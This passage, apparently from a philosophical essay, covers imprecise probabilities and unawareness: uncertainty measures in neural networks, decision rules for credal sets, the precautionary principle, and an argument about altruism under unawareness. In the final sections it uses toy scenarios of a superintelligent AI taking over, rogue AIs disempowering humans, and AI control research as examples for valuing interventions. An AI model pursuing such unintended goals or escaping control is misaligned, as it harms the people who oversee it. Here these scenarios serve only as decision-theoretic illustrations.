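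A measure's success at detecting unfamiliar images doesn't show that it is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty. In a test by Wang and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, replacing an ordinary ensemble's usual measure of epistemic uncertainty with the entropy difference raised AUROC from 0.896 to 0.938. But the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction scored 0.948 without any credal set, even though it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

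In active learning, the classifier chooses which examples people should label next. This ought to be a better test, because epistemic uncertainty should identify the examples that would teach the classifier most. But Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty worked at least as well, and clearly better on tabular data. They suggest that the problem may be their estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the principle. Either way, a high score on current measures of epistemic uncertainty is weak evidence that a classifier lacks knowledge.

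### Labels missing from the list

A better measure would not solve the problem that matters most for unawareness. Suppose every network in an ensemble divides a total probability of 1 between cat and dog. Shown a fox, the ensemble might give each label an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, which could lead a person to suspect a problem. But every network gives "neither a cat nor a dog" a probability of 0. Someone using the set to price bets would value a ticket that pays 1 if the animal is a cat or a dog at exactly 1. The doctor's old credences in A and B likewise left no probability for C, and making them imprecise would not have helped.

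Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that uncertainty about labels is also an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Some familiar images are ambiguous, such as photographs that contain several labelled objects, and standard uncertainty scores separated these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also label some unfamiliar images, such as striped textures, as confidently as familiar ones. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

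This objection also applies to epistemic uncertainty, because it shrinks as familiar data accumulates. With unlimited photographs of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a learner would become certain which classifier best separates the three, but the world would still contain just as many other things. When Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian classifier on these labels, it became worse at recognising when an image was unfamiliar as they gave it more data.

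The evidence-based set in the 2026 paper by Löhr and colleagues partly answers this, because it widens when an image's features are unlike those of the training examples. But a network learns only features that help it predict its training labels. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard measure of distance between features scored 0.537, barely above chance, because the training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs. Löhr and colleagues say their method's dependence on these features needs closer study.

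One remedy, called outlier exposure, is to train the network to spread its probability evenly over the listed labels when given extra images from outside the list. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved the recognition of most kinds of unfamiliar images, but not handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar things by more than 10 per cent. The missing possibility still gets a probability of 0, since an even spread over cat and dog still implies that the animal is one or the other.

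Adding a label for "none of these" at least gives the catch-all a probability. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra label. It then handled bottles and cans well, because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This is a practical version of Salmon's complaint about the catch-all. The network must learn what images to expect when none of the other labels applies, and it can learn this only from examples somebody has chosen.

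A credal set over the longer list could represent some of the remaining doubt. Several networks, each trained with a different collection of outside images, might assign different probabilities to "none of these" for a photograph of a hamster, giving the catch-all an interval of probabilities. The interval would depend on what the collections contained. If none of them included a small furry animal, every network might classify the hamster as a porcupine. None of the experiments described here tested this approach.

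## Decision rules for sets of probabilities

A credal set gives each option a range of expected utilities, so anyone who uses one to make decisions needs a rule for comparing ranges. Maxmin expected utility is one of several competing rules.

Suppose the doctor can give her patient only one of three treatments. Treatment 1 is worth 10 units of utility if he has A, 6 if he has B and −20 if he has C. Treatment 2 is worth 5 whichever of the three he has. Treatment 3 is a milder version of treatment 1, worth 7, 5 and −6. She still thinks A one and a half times as probable as B, and her credence in C, written c, runs from 0.05 to 0.3. The expected utility of treatment 1 is therefore

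(1 − c) × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6) − 20c = 8.4 − 28.4c

and that of treatment 3 is 6.2 − 12.2c.

| | Expected utility at c = 0.05 | Expected utility at c = 0.3 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 6.98 | −0.12 | 5.12 |
| Treatment 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.98 |
| Treatment 3 | 5.59 | 2.54 | 2.46 |

Before she thought of C, treatment 1 was the obvious choice, with an expected utility of 8.4. Now it is best only for the members of her set where c is below about 0.12, and treatment 2 is best for the rest. Treatment 3 is never best. She would choose treatment 1 if she settled on a credence of 0.08 and treatment 2 if she settled on 0.175, but she has no grounds for either.

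### Maxmin, Hurwicz and minimax regret

Maxmin picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, which here is treatment 2. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) describes this as the best she can do against an opponent who responds to her choice by picking the least favourable member of the set. Maxmin suits someone who wants a guarantee, and it nearly always gives a definite answer.

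The problem with maxmin is that it uses only the worst member of the set. Suppose her only alternative to treatment 1 were to do nothing, with a utility of 0. Treatment 1 has a positive expected utility for every c below 0.296, and that utility could be nearly 7. But at c = 0.3 it is −0.12, so under maxmin she should do nothing. If she had set her upper limit at 0.29, she should have treated him. Her choice would depend on a limit that she got from a rough guess about a blood count.

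The Hurwicz rule also considers the best case. It ranks options by

α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, trace the rule to a 1951 paper by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. Treatment 1 scores 6.98 − 7.1α, so the doctor should choose it if α is below about 0.28 and treatment 2 if α is higher. Treatment 3 never comes first.

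This rule fits some behaviour that maxmin cannot explain. Many people would rather bet on red from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than from one with red and blue balls in unknown proportions. But *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (Hill 2021) cites the economist Daniel Ellsberg's observation that many would prefer the unknown urn if there were ten colours. If α is 0.7, a bet on one colour from the unknown urn is worth 0.3. The same bet on an urn with equal numbers of each colour is worth 0.5 with two colours and 0.1 with ten. Maxmin values the bet on the unknown urn at 0 in both cases.

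However, α is hard to measure. A doctor with α at 0.8 and an interval from 0.05 to 0.3 would value each of the three treatments exactly as a maxmin doctor with an interval from 0.1 to 0.25 would. No one could tell from their choices which of them was more pessimistic and which had the wider interval. Hill proposes to separate pessimism from the width of the interval by comparing bets on an event with bets on urns where people know only the range in which the number of red balls lies. If someone is indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red from an urn with 25 to 75 red balls in 100, and also between betting against each, her interval for the event runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Even so, the doctor can't work out from her evidence what α should be. Frick and colleagues also show that standard updating rules can be ill-defined for the basic version of the model.

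An option's regret on a given member of the set is the highest expected utility available on that member minus the option's own. Minimax regret picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Treatment 2's greatest regret is 1.98, at c = 0.05, which is lower than any other option's, so this rule also picks Treatment 2. The rule is attractive because it takes account of missed benefits as well as losses.

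The rule's best-known failure is that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the doctor thinks of a fourth treatment, worth 12, 7 and −30, so that its expected utility is 10 − 40c. At c = 0.05 it is worth 8, which raises the greatest regret of treatment 2 to 3. The greatest regret of treatment 3 is still 2.46, because it occurs at c = 0.3, where the new treatment does badly. The rule now picks treatment 3 over treatment 2 and rejects the new treatment, which has a greatest regret of 7. This is a particular problem for someone whose awareness is growing, because she may keep thinking of new treatments as well as new diagnoses.

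### Maximality, interval dominance and E-admissibility

The other three rules forbid some options and permit the rest. Maximality forbids an option only if a single alternative has higher expected utility under every member of the set. It permits all three treatments because each one beats each of the others at some value of c. Treatment 1 beats both others at c = 0.05, and treatment 2 beats both others at c = 0.3. Treatment 3 beats treatment 2 at c = 0.05 and treatment 1 at c = 0.3.

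Maximality's prohibitions are hard to object to, because an option that loses to the same rival on every member of the set has a lower worst case, a lower best case and a greater maximum regret than that rival, so the first three rules would never pick it either. Maximality also becomes more decisive as she learns more. If she found out that C's probability was at most 0.1, it would permit only treatment 1. Troffaes points out that maxmin lacks this connection, since it usually selects a single option even for someone completely ignorant.

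Maximality is usually criticised for permitting too many options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jon Williamson's charge that people with credal sets will be paralysed when they have to choose between bets they cannot compare. It replies that sets are used partly because they can represent such options as incomparable. That is a reasonable defence of sets as a way to represent opinions, but a doctor who cannot compare two treatments still has to choose one, and maximality does not help her choose.

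Interval dominance is even more permissive. It forbids an option only if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative. Since treatment 2 is worth 5 and the other two could each be worth more, all three are again permissible. Interval dominance is a good first filter because it takes less computation. With 100 options, it needs 200 calculations of lowest expected utilities, whereas Troffaes's method for maximality needs 9,900.

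Interval dominance is too weak as a final rule because it compares intervals of expected value but ignores which members of the set produce their ends. Consider a variant of treatment 1 worth 10, 4 and −19. Treatment 1 has a higher expected value under every member, by between 0.26 and 0.71, so maximality forbids the variant. But the variant's expected value can be as high as 6.27, and no treatment guarantees an expected value above 5, so interval dominance allows it.

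E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi advocated, permits an option only if it is best on at least one member. It therefore permits treatments 1 and 2 and excludes treatment 3. One argument for this exclusion involves randomising. Suppose the doctor gives treatment 1 with probability 0.4 and treatment 2 otherwise. This plan has an expected utility of

0.4 × (8.4 − 28.4c) + 0.6 × 5 = 6.36 − 11.36c

which is higher than treatment 3's 6.2 − 12.2c on every member. If she may randomise in any way she likes, maximality therefore forbids treatment 3 too, and Troffaes notes that the two rules then always agree.

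The argument is weaker than it looks, because whatever the lottery's result, she will then have to give a treatment that she doesn't prefer to treatment 3. She needs a reason to go through with it instead of reconsidering, and whether she has one depends on how people should make choices over time. A patient might also object to having his treatment chosen by lottery.

A more serious problem with E-admissibility is that it can rule out safe compromises. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third option pays 2.35 either way. The first bet has the highest expected value if the chance of heads is below 0.4, and the second does if it is above. At 0.4 both are worth 2.4, so the sure 2.35 is never best and E-admissibility rules it out. But the expected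 value of the first bet could be as low as 1.2, and that of the second as low as 2.28. Maxmin and minimax regret both select the sure payment. If randomising is impossible, it seems harsh to call someone irrational for taking it.

### Bradley's counterexample and indeterminate permission

Ellsberg's most famous example uses the urn with 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". With a single credence function, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. Maxmin explains both preferences. The lowest value is 1/3 for the bet on red and 0 for the bet on blue, while it is 2/3 for the bet on "not red" and 1/3 for the bet on "not blue".

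Philosophers often use these preferences to motivate credal sets, although some experiments have found them less common than people used to think. The Encyclopedia describes one of the rival explanations, in which Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein propose that people use a rule of thumb suited to everyday life, where someone who offers a bet may have rigged it.

Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, uses the example to argue against theories by Sarah Moss, Rohan Sud and Susanna Rinard. On all three theories, a person may not turn down both of two bets, offered in sequence, that together guarantee a profit. On Moss's theory, she identifies with one probability function in her set and seldom switches to another. On Sud's, she avoids any first step that belongs to a sequence of choices that is optimal under no function in her set, if she can take a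 first step that belongs to no such sequence.

Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015) treats a credal set as a case of vagueness. On the supervaluationist account, a vague statement is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Similarly, an action is determinately permissible if it is permissible according to every member of the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible according to none. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. In the doctor's case, treatment 3 is determinately impermissible, and the permissibility of treatments 1 and 2 is indeterminate. E-admissibility also rules out only treatment 3, but it calls the other two permissible. Rinard's view accurately describes the doctor's position if her limits are vague, but she has to act without knowing that either treatment is permissible.

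In Bradley's counterexample, someone chooses between bets on red and blue for one draw from an urn, and between bets on "not red" and "not blue" for a second draw. The first marble is replaced before the second draw, and she makes both choices before seeing either result. If she chooses red and "not red", no member of her set of probabilities makes both choices strictly best. A person who follows Moss would have to switch members between the bets, and do so regularly to keep the same preferences. Sud's rule excludes the pair, and on Rinard's theory it is determinately impermissible.

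The member that gives blue exactly 1/3 does permit both choices, because it makes the bets in each pair equally good. Bradley replies that this would make her indifferent, whereas Ellsberg's subjects have a real preference. If the bet on blue paid slightly more, it would be the better bet according to that member, but someone averse to ambiguity would still bet on red.

Bradley concludes that the search for a good rule is not over. Maxmin passes both tests, at least if the person looks ahead to her later choices, but he thinks it fails because it ranks every pair of options, even though people use credal sets partly to represent suspended judgement.

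How much the counterexample matters depends on why someone has a credal set. Bradley says that defenders of sets who dismiss Ellsberg's preferences undermine part of their own case. This objection has less force against the doctor, who adopted her set when the evidence did not fix a credence in C, so she could consistently regard Ellsberg's preferences as a mistake. Maximality and E-admissibility permit those preferences if she applies the rule to each choice separately, but they would then also let her turn down the two profitable bets.

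### Betting on old and new diagnoses

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid interpret ambiguity aversion after awareness grows as a preference for betting on old states over new ones. For example, the maxmin doctor with two new diagnoses preferred a bet on A combined with a die roll, which had a probability of exactly 0.08, to a bet on C1, whose probability ranged from 0.05 to 0.15. On the Hurwicz rule, the bet on C1 is worth 0.15 − 0.1α, so she prefers the old bet only if α is above 0.7. A more optimistic doctor would prefer the bet on C1. Under maximality, she may choose either bet.

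Optimism can also matter when a known diagnosis splits in two. In *Pessimism and optimism towards new discoveries*, Dominiak and Guerdjikova (2021) model someone who had precise probabilities but may not know how to divide them among newly discovered versions of an old state. The model includes her degree of confidence in her estimate for each state that splits, and her degree of optimism or pessimism represents her attitude to the remaining ambiguity.

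The preference for old states depends on the assumption that they remain unambiguous. In the doctor's own set, the probability that the patient has A or B runs from 0.7 to 0.95, an interval as wide as the one for C. Under maxmin she would prefer a lottery with a known 15 per cent chance to a bet on C, and one with a known 80 per cent chance to a bet on "A or B". Thinking of C has made her old diagnoses ambiguous too. This is also why, under maxmin, she turns against treatment 1, which does best if one of the old diagnoses is correct.

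### Outcomes nobody has described

So far the doctor has known what each treatment would do in every case. But she can't say what a treatment would do if the patient has "something else", a disease she hasn't thought of. Treatment 2 is worth 5 whichever of the three known diseases the patient has, but it could be useless or dangerous against a fourth.

One response is to let utilities vary across the set as well as probabilities, so that each member combines a probability function with a guess about the missing utilities. Suppose "something else" has a probability of up to 0.1 and, if it is true, each treatment could be worth anything from −20 to 10, independently of the others. Treatment 3 is now best on some members. It trailed the other two by only 0.26 at c = 0.12, so when "something else" has a probability of 0.1, Treatment 3 can make up that gap if it would be about 2.4 units better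 than they would be if "something else" were true. E-admissibility therefore permits all three treatments. The other five rules give the same verdicts as before, because she has given every treatment the same range.

Without a lower limit on how bad the unknown outcome could be, every treatment would have an unlimited worst case, so maxmin could not rank them.

Maximality can fail to rule out a clearly worse option even in much easier choices. A treatment worth 3 under each of the known diagnoses is clearly worse than treatment 2, and maximality forbids it if the list of diagnoses is complete. But if "something else" can have a probability above 1/16, maximality permits the worse treatment, because some probability functions in the set assign it a higher expected value than treatment 2. On those functions, if the diagnosis is "something else", the worse treatment is worth 10 and treatment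 2 is worth −20.

She can exclude those members if she has reason to think that the two treatments would do about equally well against an unknown disease. Treatment 2 is then again better on every remaining member, however bad the unknown outcome is. Excluding them is easy to defend if the treatments are two similar drugs, since whatever makes one dangerous would probably make the other dangerous too. It is much harder to defend if one is a drug and the other is an operation.

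## Whether expecting surprises justifies caution toward unfamiliar options

When the doctor admits that her patient may have "something else", she knows that her list of diagnoses is incomplete but not what is missing from it. Economists call this awareness of unawareness. It may seem a reason to avoid the options she understands least, such as a new drug.

### The utility of the unknown

Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, show how a person's attitude to unknown outcomes can show up in her choices. In one example, she can take an old drug or a newly approved one. She lists two outcomes for each, success and failure, and adds "none of the above" to cover any side effect that nobody has imagined. Two drugs with three outcomes each give nine states, and in five of them at least one drug does something she can't describe.

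Her preferences determine a probability for each state and a utility for "none of the above", which is high if the unknown excites her and low if it frightens her. One would measure this utility by asking her to compare known outcomes with a promise to deliver whatever new outcome is discovered. The promise makes sense only in the five states where something new happens, because the other four contain no new outcome to deliver.

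Suppose the doctor is choosing between the two drugs for a patient, and a success has utility 10 and a failure 0. The old drug succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise fails. The new one succeeds with probability 0.75, fails with probability 0.2 and does something unimagined with probability 0.05. The old drug's expected utility is 7, and the new one's is 7.5 + 0.05u, where u is the utility of the unimagined outcome. If u is below −10, she should prescribe the old drug, even though she would rather bet on the new one to succeed. Karni and Vierø point out that an observer could take this pair of choices as evidence that she is aware of her unawareness. If she had only success and failure in mind, she would prescribe the drug she would rather bet on.

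She has precise credences and maximises expected utility, so caution about the unknown doesn't require a credal set. But the model only describes her fear. It would fit someone with a u of 50 just as well as someone with a u of −50, and it doesn't show whether either attitude is reasonable.

### Which situations hold more surprises

The doctor can use past surprises as a guide, as she did when she set limits for the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson expect more surprises when someone does something unprecedented or faces a decision above a certain level of complexity. For example, when scientists first sent information between computers in the late 1960s, the machines were the size of small houses, and hardly anyone foresaw pocket-sized computers with access to most of human knowledge.

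Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried this on the scale needed to counter climate change. A policy-maker might favour the plan under every contingency she can list and still reject it, because she thinks an unlisted one is likely enough and bad enough. She still maximises expected utility, but includes a placeholder for whatever she has missed. She might give the placeholder a low utility because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often been harmful. In other cases the placeholder can have a high utility. For example, people go to film festivals partly because they hope to discover a genre they have never heard of.

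### A familiar option and a novel one

The argument for caution is meant to work without evidence about whether surprises are good or bad. Its first premise is that unfamiliar options tend to have more unforeseen outcomes, so a person is more ignorant of what they are worth. Its second premise is that greater ignorance of an option's worth should count against it. The conclusion is that she should prefer the familiar option, even if the unfamiliar one looks better given what she knows. The first premise is plausible for the reasons Steele and Stefánsson give, but the second is more doubtful.

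Suppose a familiar option pays 10 and has at most a 0.02 chance of a surprise, while a novel one pays 15 and has at most a 0.2 chance. A surprise replaces the usual payoff and could be worth anything from −100 to 100. The novel option's lowest possible expected payoff is (0.8 × 15) − (0.2 × 100) = −8.

| | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar option | 7.8 | 11.8 | 24.2 |
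| Novel option | −8 | 32 | 19.8 |

Maxmin ranks options only by their worst case, so it picks the familiar one. The Hurwicz rule scores the familiar option at 11.8 − 4α and the novel one at 32 − 40α, where α is the weight on the worst case, so it picks the novel option if α is below about 0.56. Someone who gives the worst case slightly more weight than the best case would therefore still take the novel option. Minimax regret, which many people would consider a cautious rule, also picks the novel option. Maximality permits both.

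The effect of the width itself becomes clearer if we let the limit on the novel option's chance of a surprise vary. With a limit of q, the Hurwicz rule gives the option

15 + 85q − 200qα

so raising q makes it less attractive if α is above 0.425 and more attractive if α is below that. (The turning point is not 0.5 because a surprise worth 0 on average is already a loss to someone who would otherwise have received 15.) The same increase in ignorance counts against the option for one person and in its favour for another. The caution comes from a person's attitude to ignorance, not from its width. Someone who dislikes ignorance may reasonably act on that dislike, but she has not given anyone else a reason to share it.

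### A precautionary rule

Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, defend caution on the ground that surprises are often unpleasant. If most are, an analysis that covers only known risks will make poorly understood projects look better than they are. In an earlier paper, they had shown that on the standard logical account of belief, a person cannot believe that there are propositions she is unaware of. They argue that she can still infer this by induction, because if she has often discovered possibilities she had missed, she has reason to expect more.

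In their example, a regulator can approve a project or reject it, and can order a study first. Suppose the project brings a benefit of 10, and she knows of one hazard, which has an even chance of causing damage of 10. By her reckoning, approval is worth 5. In fact there is a one-in-five chance that the project has a different hazard, one she has never considered, with an even chance of causing damage of 100. The true value of approval is therefore

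(0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × −40) = −4

A study costing 2 would reveal which hazard the project has.

If some option is safe from surprises, the strong form of Grant and Quiggin's rule excludes every plan that could meet an unfavourable surprise. The regulator would reject the project and get 0, which is better than −4. But it also forbids the study, because if she found the worse hazard she would reject the project and have lost 2. Grant and Quiggin consider this too conservative. Their modified form allows a risky plan if she has a fallback that limits her loss to less than she expects to gain when there is no surprise. She can then order the study and approve the project only if it has the hazard she knew about, which is worth (0.8 × 5) − 2, or 2. They prove that, when such a fallback exists, the modified form does better than the strong form if an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not.

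The rule also affects who has to look for hazards. A developer who expects automatic approval has no reason to pay for a study, since it could only lead to a rejection. If the regulator rejects unstudied projects, the developer has to produce evidence to get approval.

The regulator doesn't know about the second hazard, so she can't work out these values herself and has to rely on how similar decisions have turned out. Grant and Quiggin deny that such induction gives her well-defined probabilities, so they treat precaution as a constraint she should satisfy before she maximises expected utility. Steele and Stefánsson would include the unknown in the calculation. Either way, the case for caution depends on what past surprises were like, and it would disappear in a field where they were mostly pleasant.

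### Welcome surprises

Some surprises are good. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, gives the example of sildenafil (Viagra), which researchers were testing for a different purpose when they discovered the side effect it is now known for. She objects to giving every unknown outcome the same utility, as her earlier model with Karni did. Suppose two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions, and someone prefers the first to no vaccine and no vaccine to the second. This person looks irrational to an observer who treats all unknowns alike, but they may expect any unknown effect of the first vaccine to be good and any unknown effect of the second to be bad. Vierø's model therefore lets the utility of the unknown vary with the option. This makes the model more realistic, but it also means that unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine whether caution is justified, because that depends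 on what kind of surprise each option is likely to bring.

Defenders of caution can reply that in some fields the record is clear enough. Suppose the chances of a surprise are exactly 0.02 for the familiar option and 0.2 for the novel one. If surprises are worth v on average, the familiar option is better whenever

9.8 + 0.02v > 12 + 0.2v

which holds if v is below about −12. If past surprises from comparable options justified a range for v from −30 to −15, the familiar option would be better on every member of the credal set, and even maximality would forbid the novel one. This is a much stronger argument for caution than the one from ignorance. It works because she has learned something about surprises, and her range for their value is far narrower than −100 to 100.

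### Surprises in the status quo

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Grant and Quiggin quote, objects that every course of action carries some risk, so a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin accept that their own rule needs a secure option and might exclude every choice without one.

Carrying on as before can be less safe than changing course. Quiggin (2013), in *Carbon pricing and the precautionary principle*, argues that the "status quo" in the rule should mean the choice that is free of surprises, if there is one. In climate policy, business as usual could set off feedbacks that nobody has thought of, such as a large release of some gas from an unsuspected source. The costs of cutting emissions are easier to predict. His central estimate is that a 90 per cent cut between 2010 and 2050 would cost about 3 per cent of GDP, and he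 thinks large errors are unlikely, so on his reading precaution favours cutting emissions.

This is a good answer to Sunstein where a secure option exists, but it no longer supports preferring an option just because it is familiar. The doctor may have left many patients untreated while she waited for a diagnosis, but if this one has "something else", waiting could also turn out badly in ways she hasn't foreseen. In the numerical example, maxmin switches to the novel option once the chance of a surprise from the familiar one could be more than about 0.16.

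### Trial runs and irreversible harm

Someone who always avoids novel options never finds out what they do. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) describes work by Halpern, Rong and Saxena in which a decision-maker can choose to "explore", which may reveal actions she didn't know she had. Under certain conditions, she can learn to act almost as well as possible in a reasonable time.

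Suppose the familiar option always pays 10, and she will face the same choice n times. If the novel option holds a surprise, it appears on the first trial and recurs every time. She could try the novel option once and return to the familiar one if it goes badly. In the worst case, this plan has an expected total of

0.8 × 15n + 0.2 × (−100 + 10(n − 1)) = 14n − 22

whereas the familiar option pays 10n. If she will face the choice six times or more, even maxmin favours the trial, by 62 to 60 when n is 6.

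Trying an unfamiliar option may not make her feel less ignorant. Karni and Vierø note that when explorers found new regions, fewer remained to be found, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA raised new questions. In their model, a discovery can raise the probability of further surprises. This might make her more wary of other unfamiliar options, but she would still know more about the one she tried.

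The calculation assumes that she can go back. If a bad result on the first trial locked her into −100 every time, the plan's lowest expected total over six choices would be −48. Irreversible harm can therefore justify caution even when good and bad surprises are equally likely and equally large. She may still be able to adopt the novel option later if she holds back and it turns out to be excellent, but she may have no remedy if she goes ahead and it turns out to be disastrous.

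Quiggin's climate example has this asymmetry. If the climate proves less sensitive to carbon dioxide than scientists expect, a country that has cut its emissions will have spent too much on other sources of energy, but its fossil fuels will still be in the ground. If the climate proves more sensitive, people will need a fallback. He thinks drastic measures might lower carbon dioxide concentrations from 450 parts per million to about 350, which scientists generally consider safe, but that starting from a higher level would leave less room to recover. One of those measures is to spray particles into the stratosphere, an untested technique that Steele and Stefánsson also use as their example of an option full of unknowns. Quiggin acknowledges that it could have unforeseen side effects.

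Being able to wait also changes what minimax regret recommends. In the original example, the greatest regret of the familiar option was 24.2, because she might have permanently missed a wonderful surprise. If she could adopt the novel option later and would lose at most 5 by the delay, the greatest regret of starting with the familiar option would fall to 5. The greatest regret of the novel option would stay near 20 if she could not undo it, so the rule would now recommend waiting. But waiting has this advantage only if she will learn something in the meantime, from a study, a small trial or other people's experience. Grant and Quiggin mention an older defence of precaution, by Gollier, Jullien and Treich, based on the value of waiting for such information.

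Missed benefits can be irreversible too. If the patient will die within a month on the old drug, the doctor can't wait five years for a longer record on the new one. She can stop the new drug if it causes an unexpected rash, so trying it leaves her more room to change her mind than keeping him on the old one, provided that the new drug's unknown effects are unlikely to kill him sooner.

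## The argument that unawareness leaves altruistic choices undetermined

Unlike the doctor, who is trying to help one patient, someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time, can't ignore most of what their choice might eventually cause. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that such a person never has more reason, based on total consequences, to choose one option than another, even when one of the options is doing nothing.

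DiGiovanni is writing for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to find out how to do the most good. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen gave them a similar warning in 2020, arguing that credences about the far future should be so imprecise that, under maximality, it is indeterminate whether giving to one charity is better than giving to another. DiGiovanni traces much of the imprecision to possibilities that nobody has conceived of.

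### Three premises

He has since divided his argument into a normative, a conceptual and an empirical premise. The normative premise is that an altruist is justified in preferring one action to another because of its consequences only if she can expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences of both actions, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough for the action to look good by some rule of thumb.

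The argument's conceptual premise is that an altruist's understanding of the consequences of her actions can be too coarse to justify any single expected value, so that choosing one would be arbitrary. She should instead keep a set of expected values and, as maximality requires, call one action better than another only if it does better on every member of the set. If neither action does better on every member, and they are not exactly equal throughout, she can't compare them.

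The empirical premise is that her understanding of total consequences is this coarse for any two actions she considers. If all three premises are true, the impartial good gives her no guidance. She may still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion, which he thinks can guide her.

### Unawareness-inclusive expected value

To apply maximality, she needs expected values that allow for possibilities she has not conceived of. DiGiovanni calls his version unawareness-inclusive expected value and builds it in four steps.

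The decision-maker first lists the hypotheses she is aware of and adds a catch-all. In a toy example where a superintelligent AI takes over, she considers that it might have goals its makers did not intend, serve relatively benevolent people, or serve relatively malevolent people. She then describes more specific versions of each hypothesis. An AI with unintended goals might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, or it might leave 1 per cent of it to humans. Next, she gives each version a precise value and adopts a set of probability distributions over the versions, given the action she is considering. One distribution might give the paperclip version 0.8 and the 1 per cent version 0.2, and another might reverse these figures. Finally, she calculates the action's expected value under each distribution, and the set of results is its unawareness-inclusive expected value. If the paperclip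 version were worth 0 and the other 0.1, the expected value of this hypothesis would be 0.02 under the first distribution and 0.08 under the second.

Oddly, when she compares actions in this way, she has no reason to favour one project over another merely because only the first is sure to beat doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, one project is worth between 1 and 2, and another is worth between −10 and 20. Only the first project is better than doing nothing on every member of the set, but neither project is better than the other.

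### Why the sets would be wide

The first of DiGiovanni's two reasons for expecting very wide sets is that little constrains the catch-all. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems realises that public sympathy for them might help a dangerous AI to take over. Perhaps she should now expect more of the consequences she has missed to be bad. To work out how many more, she would need to know how likely she was to think of this consequence under each possible account of what she has missed. But her search for hypotheses may have been biased in ways she can't measure.

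The other reason is that the hypotheses she does have are too vague to evaluate. Dividing possible futures by features, such as whether it is hard to tell if an AI is sentient, would not fix this. Ten yes-or-no features already produce 1,024 categories, and each would still contain some futures in which her campaign helps and others in which it does harm.

He illustrates the result with research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are not what their makers intended. He sorts futures into four kinds, three of which involve settling space under values that have become permanent. Those values may belong to rogue AIs that have disempowered humans, to relatively benevolent humans or to relatively malevolent ones. The fourth kind covers everything else. The research changes the probability of each kind but not its value, so its net effect is

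Σ (change in probability) × (value)

The table shows one pair of cases from his calculations. (The figure for malevolent humans follows from the others, because the changes must add up to zero.)

| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value, first case | Value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AIs | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
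| Everything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The two cases differ only in the value of a future shaped by benevolent humans. The research does good only if that value exceeds 1.42, about twice the value of a future under rogue AIs. So she can't show that the research does good just by insisting that benevolent humans would do at least as well as rogue AIs. If both futures were worth 0.7, the net effect would still be −0.0072, because half of the probability taken from rogue AIs goes to futures that are worth nothing or less.

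In another of his pairs, the values stay the same, but the research raises the probability of rogue AIs by 0.005 instead of lowering it by 0.005, and the net effect falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045. The outcome an intervention aims at must therefore be good overall, and the intervention must bring it about without side effects that outweigh it.

DiGiovanni says that he made the numbers up, since his point is that nobody has grounds for more precise ones. The calculation shows how easily the sign can change *if* all these numbers are reasonable. Whether they are reasonable depends on the empirical premise.

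### Why sandwiches are different

The argument would prove too much if it also applied to eating a sandwich, which might kill the eater in some way she has never thought of. DiGiovanni gives two reasons it does not. People understand food and their own bodies well enough that it would be arbitrary to suppose a hidden mechanism that makes an ordinary sandwich deadly. They also have a long record of success with everyday decisions, where surprises tend to be small.

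He thinks altruists have neither advantage when they try to improve the whole future. Nobody has seen a superintelligence or a civilisation spread across space. The record is discouraging too. Greaves and MacAskill, two philosophers who defend giving priority to the far future, imagine someone in the Middle Ages with the same aim, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution. More recently, early warnings about dangerous AI may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it. Skill at forecasting wars and elections, which are fairly familiar events, is little evidence that someone can judge how good a future with superintelligence or a civilisation spread across space would be.

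### Narrower sets

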